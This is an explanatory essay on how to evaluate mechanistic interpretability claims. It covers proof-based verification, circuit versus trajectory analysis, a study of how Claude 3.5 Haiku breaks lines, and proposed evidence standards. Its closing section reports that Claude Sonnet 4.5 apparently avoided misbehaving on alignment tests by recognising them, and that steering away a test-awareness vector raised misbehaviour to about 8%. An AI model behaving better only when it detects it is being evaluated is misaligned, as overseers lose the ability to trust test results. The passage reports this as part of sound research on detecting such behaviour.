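This account also explains why networks learned one four-dimensional representation far more often than another, which had puzzled readers of the first study. The smallest set of vectors that the common representation permutes has 5 members, so a complete circuit takes 25 neurons. For the rare one, the set has 10 members and the circuit takes 100 neurons. When all the representations are ranked by how often networks learn them, the order follows the size of this set rather than the dimension. Neither earlier account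 gave a reason to expect that.

### Grading an explanation with a proof

Wu and colleagues then compared the explanations using a stricter method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024). The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input.

They write a program, the verifier, that receives the network's weights and the explanation and returns a minimum accuracy. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false, so the verifier cannot take the explanation on trust. Trying all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements gives the exact accuracy but needs no understanding. A verifier with a good explanation can take a shortcut:

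1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which it prefers the right answer to any other.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible difference.

If the idealised network scores the right answer 5 points above any other, and the real network's margin can differ by at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer. If the margin can differ by 6, the verifier can't guarantee a right answer for that input, though the network may well give one.

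For all 100 networks trained on rearrangements, the coset explanation guaranteed a minimum accuracy of 0%. The explanation based on shuffled vectors guaranteed near 100% for about half the networks (at least 95% for 45 of them) and 0% for the rest, averaging 50.4%. It took about a third of the time that brute force took. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks departed from the explanation. In some, the vector $a$ varied between neurons, and in others certain pairs of vectors were missing. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams had reported, so checking for those properties would not have revealed these departures.

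A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, because the verifier assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. The guarantee also depends on how someone chooses to turn an informal account into a program. Wu and colleagues say that some of their worst-case assumptions about cosets may have been harsher than necessary. A tight guarantee is much stronger evidence, since an explanation that got the mechanism badly wrong would be unlikely to yield one with little computation. Even so, a different explanation might give an equally tight guarantee.

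*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. So far it works only on very small models. Gross and colleagues tested it on one-layer transformers without MLPs that pick the largest of several numbers, and even there, small unstructured errors added up and weakened the guarantees. Large language models have far more layers for such errors to pass through.

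### New prompts, seeds and models

Explanations that agree on the test data can disagree elsewhere if the features they refer to always occur together in that data. In the indirect-object task, for example, the rules "give the name that occurs once" and "give the name that is not the subject of the last clause" both always give "Mary" in the original sentences, so faithfulness scores on those sentences cannot distinguish them. In the altered sentences from the previous section, which mention Mary twice, the first rule no longer has an answer, while the second still gives "Mary". GPT-2 small made many more errors on those sentences but still usually chose "Mary", which fits neither rule exactly. The model may combine several cues that always occur together in the original sentences.

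Similar problems arise between training runs. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong universality, where similarly trained networks learn the same features and circuits, from weak universality, where they share only general principles. Their evidence favoured the weak version, because every network learned representations, but which ones, how many and in what order varied with the random seed. Even the weak version now looks less secure, because many of Wu and colleagues' networks departed from the best available account. Zhong and colleagues found that changing the strength of attention or the width of the network could switch it from the Clock algorithm to the Pizza algorithm, sometimes abruptly. A study of one network therefore can't show which parts of its explanation are due to the task and which are specific to that training run.

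For language models, the choice of prompts can change the circuit that a search returns. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that swapping the examples of a concept for equivalent ones, or adding and removing a few, can produce a substantially different circuit. These differences might be harmless, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that varying the inputs within a task gave circuits with different structures but interchangeable functions in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It calls this phantom specialisation, because each circuit appears specific to its own kind of input. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits differed and were not interchangeable.

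These findings need not conflict, because one study varied the inputs and the other varied the analysis. But they show that a difference in structure is hard to interpret until someone compares what the circuits do. A researcher could test this directly by running each circuit on the prompts used to find the other, then making the same interventions in both. If the circuits respond alike, the search is probably choosing arbitrarily among equivalent circuits, and the researcher can still make a claim about what they all do. If they respond differently, each circuit describes the model only under the conditions in which the researcher found it.

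The number of alternative circuits may also depend on the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that were sufficient for an answer in three families of language models and tested every subset of them. Other sufficient groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Researchers often study prompts that a model answers easily, so the circuits they find may have fewer alternatives than circuits for harder prompts.

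Stability alone is not enough either, because a search that returned the same large blocks for every task would be perfectly reproducible but explain very little about any of them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent across inputs, but were also much the same for unrelated tasks, largely because they shared MLP blocks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their tasks but varied between inputs.

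## What can each approach discover, and how can they be combined?

Circuit researchers have to choose which units to study, such as attention heads or neurons, and their choice can change the impression they get of a model. Trajectory analysis avoids this choice by describing the model's whole internal state, but it doesn't identify individual parts.

| | Trajectory analysis | Feature and circuit analysis |
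|---|---|---|
| Object of study | The whole internal state as it changes, usually across layers | Features, neurons, heads and the connections between them |
| Found without a prior hypothesis | The path's shape, speed and dimension, and the layers where it changes | Features nobody thought to look for, and the components that most affect an output |
| Likely to be missed | Which components produce the pattern, and signals with little variance | Structure spread over many components, and behaviour on other prompts |
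| Typical false positive | A curve or rotation that smooth or random data would also produce | A plausible label or faithful circuit that is one of many that fit |
| Decisive test | Comparison with a suitable null model, then moving the state along the proposed path | Interventions on the named parts for which rival circuits predict different results |
| Cost on a new model | Low: record activations on about a thousand texts | High: often a newly trained dictionary, then much work by hand for each behaviour |

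The first approach suits regularities that every layer contributes to. When Fernando and Guitchounts compared OLMo before and after training, they found that the final state's sensitivity had shrunk to a few directions, which a list of important heads would not have shown. But they could not say which heads or MLPs were responsible. The detector in *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* was trained only on reasoning problems, yet it also beat rival detectors at spotting factual errors. It likewise does not identify which component to change to correct those errors.

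Circuit analysis can identify the components involved in a behavior, usually for one narrow task. The analysis of the indirect-object circuit assigns roles to 26 attention heads, but it covers only one sentence pattern in a small model. Decomposing a model's activations into features can also split something continuous, such as a number, into many pieces that look unrelated.

### Grandmother cells and redescribed data

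Fernando and Guitchounts argue that circuit research, in searching for small sub-networks with one function each, repeats an old mistake from neuroscience. Some neuroscientists once thought the brain might represent things with specialised cells, such as a hypothetical "grandmother cell" that responds only to one's grandmother. Fernando and Guitchounts add that sparse autoencoders have linked activations to concepts but left open many questions about how models compute.

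The comparison fits research that finds a feature with a neat label and stops there, but it is less fair to the better circuit studies. A feature's direction is already a pattern across a population of units, and the attention heads in the indirect-object circuit carry out operations rather than represent single concepts. The history is also mixed. Hu and colleagues point out that lesions and stimulation showed that face-selective neurons contribute to face perception, although those experiments left open what the neurons compute.

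The opposite objection is that trajectories and other shapes in activation space only redescribe the data. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work that traces such shapes to the statistics of the training text. Neighbouring days of the week, for example, are used in similar ways, so a model may arrange the seven days in a ring whether or not it uses the ring to calculate. The objection is a good one when the only evidence is a plot. But a shape that comes from the data can still play a part in the computation, and an intervention can test whether it does.

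### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) is the most complete combination of the two approaches. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width, such as old emails. The model has to predict a line break whenever the next word would not fit, although its input contains no character counts. In the main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters including its space and full stop, so it would not fit, and Haiku gives the line break a probability of 0.79.

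The researchers first tried probes and patching alone and made little progress. They did not know that the model keeps the current count separate from the line width, or that it stores the width only at line-break tokens. They were using some of their probes to look for a blend of the count and the width.

The researchers then drew an attribution graph, using a dictionary of 10 million features. It showed features for the current position and the previous line's width feeding into features for the distance from the limit. Those combined with features for the planned word to predict the line break. But dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by reading the passages that activated them. They therefore wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and plotted each feature's activity against the character count.

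Ten features tracked the character count. Each was active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and the ranges widened as the count rose. Two were active for most counts. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular spot.

The overlap suggested that the ten features were parts of something continuous. The researchers averaged the layer 2 states for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA. Six dimensions held 95% of the variance, and the averages formed a twisting curve in that space. States rebuilt from the ten features alone followed nearly the same curve, with slight kinks. A linear probe after layer 1 had predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the model stores the count along a straight line.

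The waves in this curve are weak evidence by themselves, since PCA produces waves from any smooth series. But the cosine similarity between the averages also falls and rises as the counts get further apart. It is high for nearby counts, negative for more distant ones, and slightly positive for still more distant ones. Gurnee and colleagues show that this pattern arises when many distinguishable points have to fit into a few dimensions.

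The curve helps explain how the model compares the count with the line width. An attention head matches queries to keys by their dot product. If the model stored the count $i$ and the width $k$ as lengths along one line, the product would be proportional to $ik$, which has no peak near the limit. A curve allows one. In the simplest case, a circle, the count is at $(\cos wi, \sin wi)$ and the width at $(\cos wk, \sin wk)$. If the head rotates the count by a further angle $w\varepsilon$, the dot product is

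$$\cos\big(w(i + \varepsilon - k)\big)$$

which is largest when $i = k - \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 5$ and a width of 50, the head attends most strongly to the previous line break at 45 characters.

Some of Haiku's attention heads, called "boundary heads", do something very similar, although the model's curve is not a circle. In the residual stream, the probe directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. One boundary head raises this maximum to almost 1 and shifts it to counts slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer leaves almost no structure.

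A single boundary head can't measure how many characters remain, because its response peaks at one distance and falls off on both sides. The first head, for example, gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Gurnee and colleagues predicted from the geometry that other boundary heads must exist, and they found heads with different offsets whose combined output separates all the distances.

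Late in the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on it from words that don't. On real data, such a boundary identified line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The character count comes mostly from attention heads in the first two layers. Each head attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. This gives a rough token count, which the head multiplies by the average token length and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads across both layers reach 0.97. The output of each first-layer head lies along an almost straight line, but the sum of these outputs follows a curve.

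### Tests of the line-breaking account

Gurnee and colleagues set the six-dimensional count subspace to zero in an early layer and compared the result with that of removing a random subspace of the same size. Removing the count subspace had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

They also changed the count in the main example. If $\mu_c$ is the average state for a count of $c$, the new state is

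$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Making this change in only the six dimensions, at three neighbouring early layers, was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. A similar swap worked in the two-dimensional subspace that represents the number of characters remaining. The subspace patching illusion is less of a concern for these results than for those from trained directions, because the researchers derived the subspaces from average states rather than optimising them to change the output.

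The interventions altered the count that enters the comparison and the estimate that comes out. The evidence for the rotation in between comes instead from the boundary heads' weights and attention. The heads' attention peaked at different distances from the limit, as expected from their weights.

Another test changed only the input text. The researchers noticed that some counting heads attended to the string "@@", which marks positions in files that list code changes, as if it were a line break. Inserting "@@" into the main example, without changing the line's length, disrupted the prediction. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most had a moderate effect, but a few, mainly code symbols, had a large one. Strings that diverted more of the counting heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more.

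Code symbols might also make the model predict code instead of wrapped prose, which would disrupt line breaks without affecting the count. But "@@" also caused errors when the model compared the lengths of two lines directly, and its answers seemed to depend on the text after the symbol, which is evidence against this explanation. Repeating the insertion while holding the heads' attention at its original values would test this more cleanly.

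Several parts remain unexplained, including how the model determines a width from multiple earlier lines and how it handles words of more than one token.

### What features and geometry each contributed

| Step | Features | Geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the quantities and where they are stored | Revealed both | Failed at first, because the probes had the wrong targets |
| Storing the count | Ten overlapping ranges | One curve in six dimensions |
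| Comparing count and width | Led the researchers to a boundary head | Showed that the head performs one rotation for every width |
| Using several boundary heads | Showed many separate interactions | Explained why one head is not enough |
| Deciding whether the word fits | Found features active only when the word is too long | Showed that a flat boundary is enough |
| Choosing the next word | Supplied the whole account | Nothing |

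Features alone would have given a true but needlessly complicated explanation, a problem that Gurnee and colleagues call the "complexity tax". If ten features describe the count and ten describe the width, describing a head's behaviour takes a table of 100 interactions, which the rotation replaces with a single operation. The researchers would probably have remained stuck if they had used only geometry, because they did not know which variables to plot. That judgement is based on one team's experience, and a team with better first guesses might have managed without features.

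The curve joins average states at one layer for different counts, so it is also not a trajectory through the layers. The study is therefore good evidence for combining circuit analysis with population geometry, but it does little to support measures of movement such as velocity or path length.

### The same curve in other models

Researchers can easily check the geometry once they know which variable to look for. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the count in seven open models. A linear probe predicted it with an $R^2$ of 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.79 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2. The stronger models had smooth curves and features tuned to particular positions, though automatic labels often didn't describe what those features did. The signal was clearest in layers 3 to 18, later than in Haiku. T-Tech made no interventions, so these results are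 correlational.

T-Tech also reports that the curve completes one turn in about 155 characters in three of the models. This period may come from the sampled range rather than the models, because all the text had lines of up to 150 characters, and the first two principal components of a smooth series tend to make roughly one turn over whatever range the researcher samples. Repeating the analysis with lines of 75 characters would show whether the period changes with the range.

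The pattern doesn't extend to every ordered quantity. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar tested bracket depth, indentation, table position and numerical size in three models. They found clean curves with tiled features only where the model could compute the quantity locally from token identity. This is a little surprising, because a character count also has to add up information from many tokens.

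### Steering along a curve

Wurgaft and colleagues went from geometry to intervention without identifying a circuit. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer 28 states for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages, which formed a ring in calendar order. They then moved the state from one day to another, either along the ring or straight across it.

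Along the ring, the model's answer passed through the days in order, while on the straight path probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how unnatural the outputs were by calculating how far they fell from the range of answers the model normally gives. For weekdays, this distance was 0.34 along the ring and 0.93 along the straight path. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, it was on average 2.8 times smaller for curved paths than for straight ones.

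Some of this advantage is built in, because the curve passes through the average state for each day, and a typical "Wednesday" state will tend to produce "Wednesday". A path of straight segments from each day to the next would also visit the days in order, so comparing it with the curve would show whether the shape between the days matters.

Their reverse experiment is more informative. They started from a natural sequence of outputs and searched for internal states that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the match was weaker, at 0.47 compared with 0.24. But layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, so the ring there may be an arrangement of answers the model has already worked out rather than something it uses to work them out.

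In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) followed a path from token to token. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a thousand random numbers with an average of 300, then switched to an average of 700. The centre of the model's predictions moved quickly, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal.

The researchers also steered states from 300 toward 700. Halfway along a straight line, the predictions centred on 500 but were far too spread out. Steering along the curve of average states kept the spread closer to its proper value. The model also makes wide predictions after a real switch, so a state off this curve may still be one the model naturally produces. Because the steering acted on the last layer, where only the conversion into token scores remains, it shows how the model turns positions on the curve into predictions, but not how earlier layers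 build or use the curve.

### When the approaches disagree

The two approaches have given different answers about how language models add. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) used patching to find arithmetic circuits, which had an average faithfulness of 0.96 in Llama 3 8B. It then examined individual neurons and found that about 200 in each of the middle and late layers were enough for arithmetic. Many responded to simple patterns, such as a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of matching answers. The paper matched 91% of the most important neurons to such patterns and concluded that the models have no single algorithm for arithmetic and rely on a "bag of heuristics".

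Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the geometry in largely the same models. They described the state for a number $a$ as a generalised helix:

$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\; \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T},\; \dots\right]^\top, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Here $C$ is a fitted matrix. The part with $T = 10$, for example, tracks the last digit, and the first term tracks overall size. When they patched the fitted helix into a prompt with a different number, the right answer's logit rose by up to 7.21. Patching in the full original state raised it by 8.34, and patching in the same number of principal components raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal relevance. They also found a helix for $a+b$ at the last token and concluded that the models add with the clock algorithm.

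These findings are more compatible than the conclusions drawn from them. A neuron that responded to sums ending in 5 would implement a heuristic, but its activity would also repeat with a period of 10 as the sum increased. Many such neurons could together produce the helix for the answer. Finding this helix doesn't show how the model computed the answer, because the pizza algorithm also produces a direction that depends on $a+b$. Kantamneni and Tegmark have good evidence that the models use a helix, but less evidence that they rotate it like a clock.

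Researchers could compare the accounts directly by fitting both to the same neurons, ablating those neurons, and checking which account better predicts which sums the model then gets wrong.

In small networks trained on modular addition, population geometry removed a distinction that circuit analysis had drawn. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, grouped neurons by frequency and studied each group as a whole. In their model of the first layer, a neuron with phase $\phi$ receives

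$$\cos(wa+\phi) + \cos(wb+\phi) = (\cos wa + \cos wb)\cos\phi - (\sin wa + \sin wb)\sin\phi$$

The two sums in brackets are twice the coordinates of the pizza algorithm's midpoint, so all the neurons in such a group depend on $a$ and $b$ only through that midpoint. PCA supported this in networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of a clock and a pizza. In both, two components accounted for more than 99% of the variance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock does not occur naturally in practice.

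That is strong evidence that the two kinds of network share a first-layer representation, but weaker evidence that they share an algorithm, because later weights can use the same representation differently. The shared geometry does not explain why the two networks' outputs respond so differently to small changes in $a$ and $b$.

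## What evidence should each kind of claim require?

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had good evidence that two networks share a representation, but worded their conclusion as a claim about an algorithm. Researchers have complained about such mismatches since at least 2020, when *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argued that the field relied too heavily on intuitions built from individual examples. Its case studies were single neurons and saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output. Leavitt and Morcos encouraged researchers to keep using intuition, but to turn it into hypotheses that an experiment could refute. Later proposals are more specific about what a paper should report.

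### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, take their model from econometrics. An economist who claims that a training course raised wages has to explain why the people who took it were comparable to those who didn't, because the wage figures can't show this by themselves. Lin and Liu want interpretability papers to do the same:

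1. Say in the abstract whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. For a causal claim, name the strategy that singles out the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions would change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what happens to the conclusions if the main assumptions fail.

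Lin and Liu's slogan is "Validation is not identification." For the indirect-object circuit, they would list three assumptions: the circuit includes every pathway, patching doesn't activate parallel circuits, and the logit difference captures the behaviour. A high faithfulness score can't establish these assumptions, because its meaning depends on them.

Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers. None had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed some in passing. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness as causal support without saying what else had to be true, and three more used one with caveats. Some of the grading seems harsh. Lin and Liu record no falsifiability test for Wang and colleagues, who searched for the cases where their own circuit's completeness failed worst and published them. A disclosure rule should credit a test even if the paper doesn't label it as one.

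A second audit covered 30 papers and again found no such section. But its two coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal a section in the main text. They also often disagreed, so the number of papers that substituted a score for an argument was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. Lin and Liu acknowledge that these figures can't show how common the problem is. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on them, because a reader can't judge a causal claim without knowing what it assumes.

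Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to be more exact by stating the estimand, which is the quantity that would answer the research question if one could compute it perfectly. "Layer 12 affects sentiment" has no single estimand until it is narrowed to a quantity such as "the average change in the probability of a positive next word, over film reviews, when we move layer 12 a fixed distance along $w$." They also want researchers to state which interventions the claim covers and which explanations the evidence can't tell apart. They give the analogy of two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no amount of that data will show which of them a direction tracks.

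*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo et al., 2025) treats an explanation as a simplified program and sets out axioms for when it approximates the network. Roughly, the program's intermediate results should match the network's, and replacing parts of the network with the corresponding parts of the program should leave the output nearly unchanged. Both conditions should hold for each part separately and for everything up to that part. Checking each part separately is not enough because small errors can accumulate, as they did over a whole review in the linearised sentiment network from the earlier experiments.

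### Predictions that could fail

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability could help evaluate models if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. To be reproducible in their sense, an interpretation should hold for unfamiliar inputs as well as give the same number when the analysis is repeated. In their example, a model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a gender for the doctor, and a neuron causes it to choose the masculine "el". If every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, the neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men, which wouldn't. Testing sentences about female doctors and male nurses would distinguish between these explanations.

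Researchers also have to write down their prediction before seeing the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a 2025 standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, already requires developers to state what results would have significantly changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. Interpretability researchers could adopt both rules with little extra work. A sentence such as "we would have abandoned the coset account if accuracy had stayed above 90% after this change" is short, but it is hard to write honestly after seeing the result.

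Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, focus more on what happens after publication. Their main example is the dispute over networks that learn permutations, which took a third paper to resolve. They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms too small for a paper. They also propose a system that tracks which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that if someone later found a fault in a patching method, readers could see which claims about circuits depended on it. Guidelines would be based on what proved useful on the platform. They warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, which is a good reason to keep the guidelines minimal.

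### Models with a known answer

These rules all concern how researchers argue. Researchers can also test the methods themselves on networks whose mechanism is already known, such as transformers compiled from a program or a model trained to have a hidden goal.

Networks built to contain a known mechanism may not resemble ordinary ones. Shi and colleagues' results partly support this objection, because both compiled circuits passed every test while the two circuits from GPT-2 small failed them all. A compiled program has clean parts and no backup components. A hidden goal that researchers instill by training a model on documents about it may also leave traces that a goal acquired in ordinary training would not. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, exact patching ranked very differently on GPT-2 and on the known circuit, so a method's rank on one kind of model may be a poor guide to its rank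 on another.

Testing whether a method can recover a simple mechanism that researchers built themselves is more informative when the method fails. A method that fails probably shouldn't be trusted on a large language model, while one that succeeds has met only a minimum standard, and its error rate on natural models is still unknown.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues match some wordings to kinds of evidence, as in their refusal example. The scheme below is not a published standard, but builds on theirs, the other proposals and the tests described in earlier sections.

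| Wording | Minimum evidence | Reason to retreat to weaker wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Sentiment **is decodable** from layer 12" | A probe at a layer chosen beforehand succeeds on new texts from other sources. If the claim is that the model learned this, the probe also beats those on random-weight networks. | Topic or vocabulary predicts the labels equally well |
| "Layer 12 **affects** the tone of the text" | Changing the activation changes the output on new prompts, by more than random changes of the same size. The changed state resembles states the model really produces. | The effect comes from a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs |
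| "This head **performs** the copying" | The proposed role predicts where effects should and should not appear, and at least one plausible rival role gets some of those predictions wrong. | A rival role predicts the same results |
| "This circuit **is the mechanism**" | The evidence for "performs" covers every important part and connection. The circuit stays faithful and complete under several kinds of ablation, and a search for other pathways finds none. | Another explanation passes the same tests |

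Every claim should also include its scope, such as "in GPT-2 small, on sentences of this form." A broader claim requires evidence from new prompts, training runs or models.

By these standards, the name movers in GPT-2 small perform copying, at least on the indirect-object sentences, because their attention, weights and patching results all fit that role. The 26-head circuit that contains them doesn't yet count as the mechanism, because it did badly in the worst-case test of completeness. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the character count clearly affects the prediction of line breaks. The claim that boundary heads perform a comparison by rotating one curve onto another is nearly as well supported, since it led the researchers to predict further heads, but nobody has intervened on the rotation itself.

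A claim in one row does not always require the claims in the rows above it. For example, a component can affect the output even if no simple probe can decode anything from it. The standard in the last row may be out of reach for most behaviours of a large model. If so, that is a reason to write "a mechanism" or "part of the mechanism", which is often all a study needs.

### A worked case: attractors that correct errors

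Fernando and Guitchounts suggested that Llama 3.1 8B has stable channels that correct errors, because states they displaced in the middle layers stayed fairly close to the normal path on a plot. The claim that the residual stream has attractors that correct errors goes well beyond what that plot shows. The test proposed below is for that claim, and its numbers are only examples.

The claim first has to become precise. An error here is a shift in the last token's state that should not change the answer, such as the shift caused by misspelling "Colosseum" in "The Colosseum is in the city of". The hypothesis is that layers 16 to 27 cancel part of such a shift, and that the model answers more accurately because they do. Let $\delta$ be the shift on entering layer 16, with primes marking the shifted run. On entering layer 28, the difference between the runs is

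$$h'_{28} - h_{28} = \delta + \sum_{l=16}^{27}\left[f_l(h'_l) - f_l(h_l)\right]$$

Correction means that the sum points against $\delta$, but this doesn't guarantee that the overall difference shrinks much. Suppose the later layers cancel 60% of $\delta$ but also add a perpendicular difference 0.9 times as long as $\delta$. The remaining difference is then $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.9^2} \approx 0.98$ times as long as $\delta$, so the state has hardly come back, though a plot along $\delta$ would show a clear return. The main measure should therefore be the ratio suggested earlier for the teleporting experiment, which here is the length of the whole difference at layer 28 divided by the length of $\delta$.

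At least three other accounts could explain an apparent return:

- There may be no correction. The residual stream grows with depth, so if it becomes four times as long, a shift of constant length becomes a quarter as large in proportion. Or the output may simply ignore the shifted directions, which is plausible because Llama's final state is sensitive mainly to a few directions.
- The model may read the prompt again. Only the last token's state has changed, so attention heads can fetch the right information from the earlier tokens. That would correct errors, but it would not make the last token's state an attractor.
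- The layers may pull every state toward the average, which removes useful differences along with errors.

To tell these apart, the researcher also needs a shift that should change the answer. One option is to replace the last token's state with the one from "The Louvre is in the city of", but this works only if that state already contains information about the landmark at layer 16. The researcher can check this with exploratory patching. If the information isn't there yet, the test should start at a later layer.

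The researcher also has to prevent the correction and see what happens to the answers. One way is to make layers 16 to 27 add exactly what they added in the normal run, so that $\delta$ reaches layer 28 at full length, and then let the remaining layers run as usual.

| Account | Ratio after a misspelling | Same, with attention outputs held at normal values | Ratio after a change of landmark | Accuracy when correction is prevented |
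|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective correction in the state | Below 1 | Below 1 | About 1 or more | Falls |
| Reading the prompt again | Below 1 | About 1 or more | Below 1 | Falls |
| Pull toward the average | Below 1 | Below 1 | Below 1 | No clear prediction |
| No correction | About 1 or more | About 1 or more | About 1 or more | No real change |

Preventing the correction may create a state that the model never produces on its own. A comparison run should take a natural shift of the same length from other misspelt prompts and add it at layer 28. If only the artificial shift does damage, the cause may be the unnatural state rather than the missing correction.

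An untrained model is the first null model. A random block's response to a shift is nearly perpendicular to the shift, so it makes the shift slightly longer. If each response is a tenth as long as the shift, the ratio of final to initial length after 24 attention and MLP blocks is $1.01^{12} \approx 1.13$. A trained model's ratio should therefore be compared with a value a little above 1. The actual value could be measured in OLMo 3 7B, whose untrained weights Fernando and Guitchounts have already studied. A second null uses random shifts with the same length and covariances as those caused by misspellings, much like the surrogate data that neuroscientists use. If the ratio is just as low for the random shifts, the layers aren't responding specifically to errors.

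The method should also be tested on a case where it ought to succeed. One could train two small transformers on the same text, adding noise to the residual stream of only one during training. The noise would create training pressure for that model to learn correction. If the measure doesn't distinguish the two models, a negative result in Llama would be only weak evidence against correction there.

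The researcher then stops exploring and fixes the layers, the sizes of the shifts and the thresholds. For example, the researcher might predict a median ratio below 0.8 for misspellings, a ratio at least 0.2 higher for changes of landmark, and a drop in accuracy of at least five percentage points when the correction is prevented. The confirmatory test would use 1,000 new prompts on other subjects and from other sources. If the two conditions give different results on about 10% of the prompts, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is roughly $\sqrt{0.1/1000}$, or one percentage point, so a five-point drop would be easy to detect. Running the same test on trained OLMo and on Gemma, at corresponding depths, would show whether the finding extends beyond Llama to other transformers.

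A ratio of 1 or more for misspellings would refute the hypothesis for these layers, provided the measure had worked on the small noise-trained model. A ratio below 1 with no loss of accuracy would refute the second half of the hypothesis, because the layers would be shrinking the shift without the model needing them to. The strongest justified claim would then be "layers 16 to 27 reduce small shifts".

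Even a complete success would support only the word "correct", and "attractor" would need further evidence. Attractors have boundaries, and a state near a boundary should end up on one side or the other. To test for this, the researcher can mix the Colosseum and Louvre states in different proportions. If the states are attractors, a mixture with 30% Louvre at layer 16 might be only 10% of the way to the Louvre state at layer 28, while a 70% mixture might be 90% of the way. If the proportions stay near 30% and 70%, nothing is pulling the mixtures towards either state. The researcher has to measure internal states, because the final conversion into probabilities can make an answer switch abruptly even without attractors. The researcher should also run the test in both directions, since the unchanged earlier tokens favour whichever landmark they mention.

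This would still not identify a mechanism, because it doesn't show which parts of the network produce the cancellation. But the total response is the sum of the blocks' responses, so projecting each block's response onto $\delta$ shows how much of the cancellation comes from that block. Circuit researchers could then use the trajectory measurement to make a short list of components to test.

### Can practical work do without mechanism?

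Such a test could take months, and many interpretability researchers have more urgent work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why Google DeepMind's team stopped treating the complete reverse engineering of networks as its main goal. They want researchers to try the simplest methods first and to measure progress by proxy tasks, concrete tests that stand in for a goal researchers can't yet study directly.

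Their leading example comes from Anthropic. In a set of alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers raised the rate to about 8% by subtracting a vector associated with being tested, and they didn't need to know how Sonnet recognises a test to do this. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the much more elaborate sparse autoencoders did no better.

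The example also shows where some understanding is needed. Nanda, Engels and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a model was reacting to the test or the intervention had side effects. If random vectors of the same length also raised the rate to 8%, the result would be no evidence of how Sonnet behaves when it believes a situation is real. So a pragmatic researcher still needs the evidence required for an "affects" claim, including its controls, even without trying to establish an "is the mechanism" claim.

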